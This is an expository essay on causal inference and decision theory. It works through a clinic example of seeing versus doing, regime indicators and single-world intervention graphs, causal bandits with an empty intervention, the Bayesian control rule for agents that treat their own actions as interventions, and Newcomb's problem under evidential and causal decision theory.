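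$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid do(X_i=x_i'))=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)} & \text{if } x_i=x_i'\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of $X_i$. In the clinic's records, the division reweights the treated patients. The 400 treated severe patients represent all 500 severe patients, so their 200 recoveries count as 200/0.8 = 250. The 60 recoveries among treated mild patients count as 60/0.2 = 300. The total is 550 recoveries per 1,000 patients. This works only because the doctors treat some patients in each group. If they never treated a mild case, the records would contain no treated mild patients to reweight.

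Leaving the doctors alone keeps all three factors, and 610 of the 1,000 patients recover. If the manager can see severity, she could also use it in a rule of her own. Treating only severe patients gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, or 650 patients.

| What the manager learns or does | Probability of recovery |
|---|---|
| Learns that a patient received the treatment | 0.52 |
| Learns that a patient did not receive it | 0.70 |
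| Has every patient treated | 0.55 |
| Withholds the treatment from every patient | 0.55 |
| Leaves the doctors alone | 0.61 |
| Has only the severe patients treated | 0.65 |

Doing nothing about the treatment is therefore worth 0.55 if it means withholding the treatment from everyone, and 0.61 if it means leaving the decision to the doctors. Leaving it to the doctors is better than treating everyone or treating no one because they mostly treat the patients whom the treatment helps. The highest number in the table, 0.70, isn't the value of any option.

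Seeing and doing sometimes give the same answer. According to Pearl, they do whenever the causes of the variable are connected to the outcome only through that variable. The clinic would meet this condition if the doctors tossed a coin to decide each patient's treatment. The answers also match once we know how ill the patient is, since a severely ill patient who is treated has a 0.5 chance of recovery no matter who chose the treatment.

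### A switch with an idle setting

Pearl's alternative to deleting a factor is to add a variable, $F$, to the graph. $F$ has an arrow into treatment and three settings, $do(1)$, $do(0)$ and *idle*. At $do(1)$, the probability of treatment is 1 whatever the severity, and at $do(0)$ it is 0. At idle, it is the doctors' usual 0.8 or 0.2, depending on severity.

With the switch $F$ in the model, ordinary conditioning is enough, provided that we condition on the right variable. The probability of recovery is 0.55 given $F=do(1)$, 0.52 given $F=idle$ and that the patient received the treatment, and 0.61 given $F=idle$ alone.

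Pearl objected that older decision theory used symbols for actions only as labels for probability distributions. A modeller with one distribution for action $A$ and another for action $B$ could not work out what would happen if someone did both. A graph with a switch on every variable solves this problem. Each switch for a yes-or-no variable can set it to yes, set it to no, or stay idle, so ten such variables give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations of settings. The modeller can calculate the effects of each combination from the same ten factors. The combination in which every switch is idle is the original model, so leaving everything alone needs no extra assumptions about effects.

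The manager can therefore estimate the value of leaving the doctors alone by counting recoveries, as long as next year's patients and doctors resemble last year's. To estimate the value of either uniform intervention, she also needs records of severity or some other way of correcting for it.

The computer scientist David Heckerman describes a similar device, the *set decision*, in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (Heckerman, 2013), a paper that dates from 1995. In his example, a car battery is either good or bad, and the decision maker can make it good, make it bad, or do nothing and leave its condition to the usual causes. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, turn this into a formal requirement. When every set decision is at "do nothing", the model must have the same consequences as it had before the set decisions were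 added. They also allow set decisions that nobody could carry out in practice.

Dawid uses a *regime indicator* with the values 1, 0 and $\varnothing$. At 1 the patient receives the treatment, at 0 she receives the control, and at $\varnothing$ something outside the analyst's control determines which she receives. The indicator has no probability distribution, because it only marks which regime is in force. Pearl's switch can have any distribution, since the calculations always condition on it. Unlike Pearl, Dawid attaches indicators only to variables on which an intervention makes sense, so in the clinic treatment would have one but severity would not.

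The indicator makes it possible to state exactly when records from the observational regime are a guide to an intervention. In the simplest case, recovery is independent of the indicator given the treatment:

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp F_T \mid T$$

This condition requires that treated patients do equally well whether the treatment arose naturally or by intervention. It fails at the clinic, where treated patients recover at a rate of 0.52 in the observational regime and 0.55 under the intervention. Two weaker conditions do hold. The mix of severe and mild patients is the same in every regime, and so is the recovery rate given treatment and severity. These two conditions are enough to calculate the recovery rate of 0.55 under the intervention from the records.

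In Dawid's decision problem, the choice is between regimes 1 and 0, and the observational regime, $\varnothing$, only supplies data. That is reasonable for his example of a person with a headache, because only she can decide whether to take the aspirin. But if the hospital manager chose only between 1 and 0, she would be indifferent at 0.55 and would overlook the better option of not interfering, which gives her 0.61. She can add $\varnothing$ to her options within the formalism, but she first has to recognize that not interfering is an option.

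### What counts as setting a variable

An action counts as setting a variable only if its side effects all follow from the change in that variable. In Heckerman's example, blowing up a car makes the battery fail but also empties the fuel tank, so it doesn't count as setting the battery's state. Pouring out the battery fluid does, because its only side effects are those of a dead battery.

Heckerman and Shachter think this causes trouble for anyone who takes atomic interventions as a starting point. They imagine giving a person a large sum of money that he knows is stolen. The model has one variable for whether he considers himself wealthy and another for whether he is happy. If he doesn't care where the money came from, the gift is an atomic intervention on wealth. If he does care, as is more typical, the gift also affects his happiness directly, so it isn't atomic. We therefore have to know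 what causes happiness before we can tell whether the gift is atomic, so we can't use atomic interventions to explain what a cause is.

Their alternative starts from a simpler idea, unresponsiveness. A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in each possible state of the world, it would have the same value whatever the decision maker chose. For example, if someone bets on a coin toss and the person tossing the coin doesn't know about the bet, the result of the toss is unresponsive to the bet, because the coin would land the same way if the bettor had chosen differently. Whether the bettor wins is responsive to the bet.

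They prove that if a variable is unresponsive to a decision, it is probabilistically independent of it. An unresponsive variable has the same value under every choice, so only information about the state can change its probability. The proof assumes that the choice provides no such information, whereas evidential decision theory allows a choice to be evidence about the state. In the clinic, severity is unresponsive to the manager's decision. If she has everyone treated, a treated patient is still as likely to be mild as severe, but if she leaves the doctors alone, a treated patient has an 80% chance of being severe.

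The converse of the theorem is false, since equal averages do not establish that acting makes no difference to anyone. With a fair coin, either bet has a 1/2 chance of winning, even though each wins exactly when the other loses. In the clinic, the probability of recovery is 0.55 whether the manager has everyone treated or no one, so a study comparing these policies would find no average effect. Yet at least 20% of severe patients recover only if they receive the treatment, and at least 20% of mild patients recover only if they don't.

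To define an atomic intervention, Heckerman and Shachter need a version of unresponsiveness that holds some variables fixed. A variable $X$ is unresponsive to a decision $D$ *in states limited by* $Y$ if any two choices that lead to the same value of $Y$ in a given state also lead to the same value of $X$:

$$X(s,d)=X(s,d')\quad\text{whenever}\quad Y(s,d)=Y(s,d')$$

Here $s$ is any state, and $d$ and $d'$ are any two of the choices.

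An atomic intervention on a variable must have the right settings and meet two other conditions. The variable must respond to the intervention, and every other variable must be unresponsive to the intervention in states limited by that variable, so that all of the intervention's effects pass through it.

If someone already considers himself wealthy, a gift of stolen money leaves that opinion unchanged, but it may make him less happy than he would have been without it. The gift therefore fails the test. A modeller can check other interventions the same way, by finding cases where the variable would have had the intended value anyway and asking whether the intervention still changes something compared with doing nothing.

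Medical interventions can also fail this test. A secret injection sets whether a patient takes a drug, if the drug has no placebo effect. Physically forcing the patient to take it may not qualify, because force can worsen her condition. A small payment for taking the drug probably qualifies, but a large one may not, because she could spend the money on better health care.

### Dawid and Pearl on counterfactuals

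Dawid aims to handle causes with the ordinary tools of statistics, by comparing probability distributions across regimes. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, objects that this excludes a class of questions. He arranges causal questions on a ladder, with observation on the first rung, intervention on the second and counterfactuals on the third. Dawid's indicators reach the second rung but not the third, so they cannot express, for example, whether a particular patient who received the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it.

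We can ask a third-rung question about the clinic, like the earlier one about how many smokers would be saved by quitting. The share of severe patients who would recover with the treatment but not without it could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

Pearl would answer with a *structural causal model*, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an unobserved disturbance. In his reply, Dawid argues that such models are unnecessary on the first two rungs and hopelessly ambiguous on the third. In the clinic, the share could be 20% under one structural model and 50% under another, and no experiment with the treatment could distinguish them. Dawid also doubts the usual assumption that the disturbances, and nothing else, would stay the same if the patient had received something different. So Pearl is right that Dawid's framework leaves these questions out, but answering them with structural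 models requires further assumptions, which data on treatments may not be able to test.

They also disagree about whether to draw the switch at all. Pearl used a variable with three regimes in 1993 but soon gave it up as clutter. He argues that the information needed to place the switch correctly must already be in the graph. Suppose a graph contains only treatment and recovery, joined by an arrow. Reversing the arrow does not change what the graph implies about passive observation. But if we attach a switch to treatment, the switch can affect recovery only if the arrow runs from treatment to recovery. Pearl concludes that the causal judgement comes first and the switch adds nothing to it.

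Dawid replies that he never starts from a purely observational graph. On his reading, neither does Pearl, whose arrows already include the assumption that a variable depends on its direct causes in the same way in every regime, so the switches are implicit in Pearl's graphs. If that is right, much of this part of the dispute is about notation. Drawing the switches still helps someone who has to keep track of inaction, because the diagram then shows the idle setting and shows that nobody can set severity.

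Dawid's approach is weaker on causes that nobody can manipulate. Pearl wants to say that the moon causes the tides without inventing an intervention on the moon. Dawid accepts that he did not design his theory for such cases. He suggests treating them as relationships that stay the same across settings, such as cities or hospitals, but does not develop the idea.

### What the doctor would have done

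Richardson and Robins start from *potential outcomes*, a framework in which each patient has one outcome for every treatment she might receive. In *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2023), they show that Dawid's theory, after some changes, has the same form as their own graphs. A variable that Dawid added in 2021, the *intention to treat*, links the two. It records the treatment a patient would receive if nobody intervened, and it keeps that value even if someone intervenes to change the treatment.

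In the clinic, this variable explains why leaving alone does so well. Suppose a doctor's intention depends on severity and otherwise tells us nothing about the patient's prospects. Of the patients whom doctors intend to treat, 80% are severe, so without treatment they would recover at a rate of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40. The other entries follow in the same way:

| | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
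|---|---|---|
| Doctor intends to treat (half of patients) | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Doctor does not intend to treat (the other half) | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Each column averages 0.55, the value of the corresponding uniform intervention. Leaving the doctors alone combines 0.52 from the top row with 0.70 from the bottom row, which averages 0.61. The treatment raises recovery by 12 percentage points among the patients doctors choose to treat and would lower it by 12 points among the rest. A manager who could see the doctors' intentions but not how severe the illness was could do no better than to let the doctors act on those intentions.

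Richardson and Robins draw this distinction by splitting the treatment variable into two halves. One half receives the arrows from severity and holds the intended treatment. The other sends the arrow to recovery and holds the value that someone sets. They call the result a *single-world intervention graph* because each graph describes the consequences of just one combination of interventions.

The two halves need a rule to connect them, which Richardson and Robins call *distributional consistency*. If a patient would have received the treatment anyway, giving it to her by intervention changes nothing. Equivalently, setting every patient's treatment to whatever she would have received has the same results as leaving everyone alone. The stolen money lacked this property, which Richardson and Robins regard as part of what it means for an intervention to be ideal.

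Dawid's graph has three nodes for treatment: the intended treatment, the treatment actually given and the regime indicator. The intended treatment and the indicator together determine the treatment given. Richardson and Robins object that this redundancy obscures the assumptions and complicates the standard rules for reading independence off a graph, so they remove the treatment actually given. The resulting graph matches their split graphs, with the non-idle settings of the indicator in the role of the fixed halves.

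This reconciles Dawid's approach with one version of potential outcomes, but not with Pearl's third rung. The share of severe patients who recover only with treatment depends on how the same person would fare under two different interventions, and no single-world graph contains both. Richardson and Robins, like Dawid, are wary of the assumptions needed to calculate that share. They point out that users of structural models typically assume independent disturbances, which nobody can test, and that this assumption yields conclusions no randomised experiment on the observed variables could establish.

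### Learning when the empty intervention is an arm

So far the manager has known all the probabilities. A *multi-armed bandit* is a model of an agent that has to learn them by trial. In each round the agent picks one of several *arms* and receives a random reward, aiming to maximize its total reward over many rounds. In a *causal bandit*, each arm is an intervention on a causal graph. *Causal Bandits* (2016) includes the *empty intervention*, which sets no variable, and writes it $do()$.

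What an agent can learn can depend on whether its list of arms includes doing nothing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) models a clinic as a standard bandit with two arms, $do(X=0)$ and $do(X=1)$. If the manager's clinic had only these arms, a learning program would settle on a recovery rate of 0.55, however many patients it had data on. On average, 60 fewer patients per 1,000 would recover than if the doctors were left alone.

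The loss can be much larger. Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018), give an example in which $Z$ affects $X$ and $X$ affects the reward $Y$. An unobserved fair coin $U$, with values 0 and 1, affects both $Z$ and $Y$:

$$Z=1-U,\qquad X=Z,\qquad Y=X\oplus U$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that $Y$ is 1 if $X$ and $U$ differ, and 0 if they are equal. If the agent leaves everything alone, $X$ is always the opposite of $U$ and the reward is always 1. If it sets $X$ to 0 or 1, $X$ no longer depends on $U$ and differs from it only half the time, so the average reward falls to 0.5. Setting $Z$, or both variables, also gives an average of 0.5. An agent that sets both variables in every round therefore earns half as much on average as one that never intervenes, even though it has more control over $X$ and $Z$.

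Leaving part of the system alone can also be best. Lee and Bareinboim ran a simulation on a graph with two variables that the agent could set. The best action was to set one and leave the other to its usual causes. A program that always set both fell further behind the longer it ran.

Trying every combination is slow, because two yes-or-no variables already give nine arms, counting the empty one. Lee and Bareinboim therefore use the graph to discard arms. They first remove redundant interventions. In the example, setting $Z$ has no further effect once the agent has set $X$, so it need not try the arms that set both. They then keep a set of variables only if there is some way of filling in the graph's probabilities for which intervening on that set is better than any alternative. For a graph in which $Z$ affects $X$ and $X$ affects the reward, the result depends on the hidden common causes:

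| The reward shares a hidden cause with | Arms that could be best |
|---|---|
| neither variable | set $X$ |
| $Z$ only | do nothing, or set $X$ |
| $X$ only | set $X$, or set $Z$ |
| both $Z$ and $X$ | do nothing, set $X$, or set $Z$ |

When there is no such hidden cause, doing nothing can't be strictly better than the best setting of the reward's direct causes, because its value is an average of the values of the different settings. This argument doesn't apply to the clinic, because its 0.61 is an average of 0.52 and 0.70, which are not the values of any intervention. In the third row of the table, doing nothing is discarded for a related reason. Its value is an average over the settings of $Z$, so the best setting of $Z$ is at least as good. *Chronological Causal Bandits* (2021) has an example with nine arms in which only the four that set a single variable are kept, and the five discarded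 include the empty intervention.

The method assumes that the agent knows the graph but not the probabilities. If the manager's graph left out severity, treatment and recovery would appear to have no common cause. She would then discard the arm that leaves the doctors alone, and no later result could correct the mistake because she would never try that arm.

The manager can measure severity but cannot set it. With severity in the graph and no hidden causes, the best arm would set both severity and treatment, making everyone mildly ill and withholding the drug. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) avoids this by excluding variables that the agent cannot set. The manager then compares the two uniform interventions with the empty one, as before.

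To reach 0.65, she needs an arm that is a rule, such as "treat if severe, otherwise don't." *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) defines an arm as a variable and a policy for setting it based on what the agent observes. The agent chooses which variable to control before it sees the case. In the more familiar *contextual* bandit, the agent sees the case first and then chooses both the variable and its value.

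### Acting in order to observe

An agent can also leave a system alone in order to learn about it. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, define actions in a way that allows this. An action consists of an intervention $\vec X\leftarrow\vec x$, which sets the variables in $\vec X$ to the values $\vec x$, and a set $\vec Y$ of variables whose values the agent then observes. Its value includes its immediate utility and the discounted benefit of making better choices later. $\vec X$ can be any subset of the variables whose values the model explains, including the empty set, so an action may set nothing and only observe. But the modeller still has to include such an action in the list of available actions. Halpern and colleagues never name an empty intervention, and every action in their examples sets a variable.

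Such an action would be useful to the manager, who could leave the doctors alone for a year and record severity, treatment and recovery. The doctors treat some but not all patients in each group, so she could use these records to estimate the value of every option in the clinic, provided that severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery.

An example from Halpern and colleagues shows what can happen without it. A variable $X$ takes the value $m$ if nobody intervenes, and the agent can set it to $r$ or $l$. She considers two models. In one, $r$ pays off 75% of the time and $l$ 50% of the time. In the other, the rates are reversed. In reality, the payoff arrives half the time whatever the value of $X$. If she keeps choosing $r$, she sees a success rate of 50%, which supports the model that favours $l$. She switches to $l$, sees 50% again, and eventually switches back, and she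 keeps alternating in this way forever.

Adding the empty intervention would let her discover that both of her models are wrong. Both imply that $X=m$ never pays off, but if she left $X$ alone, she would be paid about half the time, and a single payment would refute both models. However, she sees no reason to try it, because both models predict a payoff of zero and she therefore expects neither a reward nor any information.

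Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who suspects that her models are incomplete. She gives each action a probability of producing something she cannot explain, and a value for making such a discovery. If both are high enough for the empty intervention, she will leave $X$ alone and watch.

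## Keeping an agent from treating its own actions as evidence

Suppose a hospital trains a program on the prescriptions of specialists. Half of the recorded infections are bacterial and half are viral. The specialists had a laboratory result for each patient, and they ordered an antibiotic for 90% of the bacterial infections and 10% of the viral ones. The program then takes over prescribing on a ward that gets no laboratory results.

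If we see a specialist order an antibiotic, the probability of a bacterial infection rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because the specialist knew the result. The program doesn't have the result, so its own order should leave the probability at 0.5. But if it conditions on that order using the probabilities it learned from the records, it also arrives at 0.9, because the orders in the records were placed by specialists who knew the result.

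The remedy is to treat the order as an intervention, which drops the factor for how specialists choose. Let $\theta$ be the type of infection, $a$ the order and $o$ whatever the program observes next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, compare the two calculations:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

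Suppose that after an antibiotic, the fever persists until morning with probability 0.4 if the infection is bacterial and 0.6 if it is viral. The program's probability for a bacterial infection then develops as follows:

| | Order treated as an observation | Order treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the order | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After the fever persists | 0.86 | 0.40 |
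| After a second day with the same order and the same fever | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The fever is evidence for a virus, but the program in the middle column assigns a rising probability to a bacterial infection. Each order multiplies the odds of a bacterial infection by nine, and each morning with a fever reduces them by only a third.

Doing nothing can cause the same error. The specialists gave no antibiotic to 90% of viral patients and 10% of bacterial ones, so a program that conditions on its own inaction assigns a 90% probability to a viral infection. After three such days with no new observations, the odds in favor of a viral infection reach 729 to 1. A monitoring program could likewise assign a high probability to all being well merely because it has not raised an alarm.

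Whether an action is evidence also depends on the direction of causation. In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program copies the expert without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Conditioning on its choice then gives the prize a probability of 1, whichever box it picked, although the true chance is 1/2. If opening a box caused the prize to be there, a probability of 1 would be correct. The program therefore needs a causal model as well as the frequencies in its records.

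### The Bayesian control rule

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) turns this remedy into a general rule. It considers a designer who has a suitable expert for each possible environment but does not know which environment the agent will face. The designer wants a single agent that behaves as much like the right expert as possible. Ortega and Braun measure the difference between the agent and that expert by *relative entropy*, the average number of extra bits needed to encode a sequence with the wrong probabilities.

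They first minimise this quantity for an agent that conditions on its whole history. The solution is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, which gives more weight to an expert the better it predicts both the actions and the observations so far. That weighting is right for someone watching an expert, but an agent that uses it while producing the actions itself makes the hospital program's mistake.

They then treat past actions as interventions and prove that the new problem has a unique solution, the *Bayesian control rule*:

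$$P(a_{t+1}\mid \hat a_{1:t},o_{1:t})=\sum_m P(a_{t+1}\mid m,a_{1:t},o_{1:t})\,P(m\mid \hat a_{1:t},o_{1:t})$$

Here $m$ ranges over the environments, and a hat marks an action as an intervention. The weight of each environment depends only on its prior probability and on how well it predicts the observations:

$$P(m\mid \hat a_{1:t},o_{1:t})\propto P(m)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(o_\tau\mid m,a_{1:\tau},o_{1:\tau-1})$$

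To follow the rule, the agent draws an environment at random according to the current weights, acts as the expert for that environment would, and updates the weights on what it observes. After the first morning of fever, the hospital program would order an antibiotic with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. If it had conditioned on its own order, the probability would be 0.79.

The quantity the theorem minimises already treats past actions as interventions, so the theorem does not independently prove that they are. The reason for treating them this way is causal, since the agent chose them without access to the hidden fact. Ortega and Braun explain in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (2013) that an agent can be surprised by its observations but not by actions it chose itself.

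The 2013 paper also connects the rule to William Thompson's 1933 proposal for comparing two drugs. Each drug goes to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one. This keeps an unlucky start from permanently ruling out a good drug.

The Bayesian control rule does not maximise expected utility, and there is a better method for a bandit with known prior probabilities and discounted rewards. However, the computation needed to find the policy with the highest expected utility usually grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the rule avoids that search.

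The rule also does not always lead to the right expert's behaviour. Two hypotheses may differ only in situations that one policy reaches and another does not. The agent then has to follow the policy that reaches those situations for long enough to tell the hypotheses apart. Ortega and Braun prove convergence under additional conditions, one of which limits how far the accumulated evidence can deviate from its average.

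### The same error in sequence models

A *sequence model* predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models are sequence models for text. One way to turn a sequence model into an agent is to train it on an expert's actions and observations, then carry out whatever action it predicts. An agent built this way can mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call a *self-delusion*.

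An experiment with a five-armed bandit demonstrated the problem of an agent treating its own actions as evidence. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm picks it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Two programs imitated the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best, in three runs each. The program that treated its past actions as interventions chose the best arm in 14 of the 15 final rounds (the last five of each run). The program that conditioned on its past actions, treating them as evidence about which arm was best, did so in only 5 of 15, all in the same run. In another run, it chose the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds.

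Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the result. If the program conditions on its choice of an arm, the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any particular rival, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 3, so a losing round still doubles them. If the program instead treats its choice as an intervention, a loss cuts the odds to a third.

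For a language model, the text it generates is an action, and the text a user enters is an observation. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that the text does not contain. If the model generates "cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then conditions on that sentence, it treats the sentence as evidence about the menu, as if someone who had seen the menu wrote it. Ortega and colleagues expect this error to be small when the observations reveal enough about the hidden facts, and large when they are ambiguous.

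In 2021, Ortega and colleagues proposed a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. The program takes an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what the right action would have been. The program's score depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, but the episode continues from the program's own action. The method requires an expert to be available during training, because once the program departs from a recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem at the time.

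Imitation can work if the learner sees what the expert saw. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues give examples in which copying matches the expert's performance, and show that this is no longer guaranteed when an unobserved factor influences both the expert's action and the outcome. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) links the problem to a known error in automated driving. A program that sees the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the brake light is on, although the light only shows that the car was already braking.

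Another shortcut is to have a sequence model predict what an expert would have done, given that things turned out well. Ortega and colleagues object that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal can give the agent false information about the hidden facts.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) identifies a separate flaw, in which an agent chooses an action without accounting for how it will itself act later. Suppose that past drivers in a race took each of two roads equally often. The lower road wins 60% of the time. The upper road leads to a junction where one turn always wins and the other always loses, and past drivers turned at random. About 55% of past winners took the lower road, so a program conditioned on winning is more likely to take it. But the same program would always take the winning turn at the junction, so the upper road would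 win every time. Better predictions of past drivers would not correct this. A common remedy is to train the program further on its own actions.

### Experiments with language models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes *self-conditioning*, in which a language model makes more errors when its earlier errors are still in the text it receives. Gemma3 12B worked correctly for longer when it received only its most recent turns, but this remedy only suits tasks that don't depend on earlier turns. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes this research and reports that larger models in the Qwen3 family also showed the effect, but that it disappeared in "thinking mode", where a model generates reasoning before its answer.

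Self-delusion would explain this pattern, because errors in a text are evidence that the writer is careless. Simple copying could also explain it, without any inference about a hidden fact such as carelessness. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small language models that repeat a command they have just seen fail, and isolates the effect of having the command's text in the log. It cites earlier work in which the more often a sentence had appeared, the more likely it was to recur.

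*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the source of the text matters. A model that could see its own earlier answer was more likely to keep it. When the experimenters attributed the answer to another model of similar size, showing it made no significant difference. The model switched answers 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. This is roughly the reverse of what one would want, because a model's own earlier answer usually gives it no new information, while another model's answer may.

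None of these experiments tests for self-delusion directly. A direct test would need a hidden fact, like the laboratory result, that the writers of the training examples knew. It could then compare the model's estimate of that fact after its own uninformed action with its estimate after an informed person takes the same action.

### Newcomb's problem

The hospital program's order has no real connection with the infection. In other cases, an agent's choice is connected with a hidden fact without causing it. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise has left that box empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever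 choice the agent makes.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two rival theories as formulas that differ in one factor. With $s$ for the hidden state, $e$ for what the agent receives and $u$ for its utility:

$$\text{Evidential: }\sum_{e}u(e)\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

$$\text{Causal: }\sum_{e}u(e)\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

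Evidential decision theory updates the probability of the hidden state on the act under consideration, and causal decision theory does not. If $p$ is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, the options have these values in dollars:

| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 1,000,000$p$ |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 1,000,000$p$ + 1,000 |

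Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, while under causal decision theory it should take both, whatever the value of $p$.

The best argument for taking both boxes is that the contents are already fixed. A friend who could see into the opaque box would want the agent to take both, whether it was full or empty. The best argument for taking only the opaque box is that about 990 of every 1,000 people who do so leave with a million dollars, compared with about 10 of every 1,000 who take both. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly. They argue that most people who took both boxes faced an empty opaque box, so leaving the $1,000 behind would not have won them the million.

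Everitt and colleagues pair this case with one that favours the causal approach. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose petting is worth 1, having the parasite is worth −10, and the probability of infection is 0.6 for those who pet the kitten and 0.4 for those who don't. Petting then has an evidential value of 1 − 6 = −5, compared with −4 for refraining. An agent that maximises evidential value therefore gives up the pleasure of petting to avoid evidence that it is infected, even though refraining has no effect on whether it is.

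Defenders of evidential decision theory reply with what is often called the *tickle defence*. If the parasite works by making its host want to pet the kitten, an agent who notices that desire already has the evidence of infection, and whether it then pets the kitten provides no more. The reply succeeds only if the agent can observe its own desire and the parasite does not influence the choice in some other way.

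Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers obtain. By that standard, causal decision theory fails in Newcomb's problem and evidential decision theory fails with the kitten. Two-boxers would reject the standard, since the dispute is partly about whether the rational choice must be the one whose followers end up richest. (Functional decision theory, a third approach, evaluates the output of the agent's decision procedure.)

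An evidential theorist does not have to endorse the hospital program's reasoning, which mistakenly uses the specialists' habits as a model of the program's own. The program has, or could have, the information that it acts without a laboratory result. An accurate model of its behavior would make it equally likely to order a given antibiotic for either infection, so conditioning on the order would leave the probability at 0.5.

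### Acting more than once

For a series of choices, evidential decision theory splits into two versions. Before each observation, the agent can update on its next action alone or on its whole future policy. Everitt and colleagues describe the first as "what I do next" and the second as "the kind of agent I am". The versions use these probabilities for the hidden state, where $h$ is the history so far, $a_t$ the next action and $\pi_{t:m}$ the policy from now until the last step $m$:

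- action-evidential: $P(s\mid h,a_t)$
- policy-evidential: $P(s\mid h,\pi_{t:m})$
- causal: $P(s\mid h)$

Causal decision theory does not split into separate action and policy versions, because intervening on a later action provides no evidence about what the agent will observe now. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action.

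Programs for all three theories were run on several problems. In one, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may meet a kitten later. In another, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. In a third, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing.

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
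|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, then perhaps a kitten | see the doctor, don't pet | skip the doctor, don't pet | see the doctor, pet |
| Contract before the prediction | don't sign, take one box | don't sign, take one box | sign, take one box |
| Chance to look first | don't look, take one box | don't look, take one box | indifferent to looking, take both |

The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it knows that it would not pet a kitten. It counts this as evidence of good health, which makes treatment seem less necessary, even though it may never have a kitten to refrain from petting. The evidential agents also refuse a free look into the box, because they would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

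Even the causal agent treats its *past* actions as evidence, since they are part of $h$. If it used the specialists' habits as its model of itself, it would give a bacterial infection a probability of 0.5 while evaluating the order and 0.9 once the order was in its history. The Bayesian control rule would give 0.5 both times. They disagree because Everitt and colleagues use $P(a\mid s)$ to describe how the hidden state influences the agent itself, as the parasite does, while Ortega and Braun use it to describe an expert who knew the hidden state. A modeller should therefore check whether anything in the world connects the hidden state to the agent's own choice.

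The causal agent's choice also depends on what the modeller counts as part of the hidden state. If the modeller leaves out the hidden state and keeps only the probabilities of actions and observations, the causal agent makes the same choices as the action-evidential agent, while the evidential agents' choices don't change. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

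### Probabilities for one's own acts

Evidential calculations cannot condition on an action with probability zero, so Everitt and colleagues require a model to give every available action some positive probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need these probabilities. Ortega and colleagues point out that its actions only select which distribution applies, so they aren't themselves treated as evidence. Dawid's decision variables work the same way.

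Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deliberating can assign probabilities to their own possible acts. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts it compares, and Isaac Levi held that people cannot predict their own choice while they are deliberating about it.

One argument on their side concerns the common practice of measuring a person's degree of belief by the price she would pay for a bet. Suppose a commuter can pay 40 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if she takes the train. Once she has the ticket, she has a new reason to take the train, so the price she would pay reflects what she wants as well as what she expects. Levi also argued that if an agent is certain she will choose rationally and knows which option is best, she is certain she won't choose the others. On his view, the others are then no longer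 options for her, and she has nothing left to decide.

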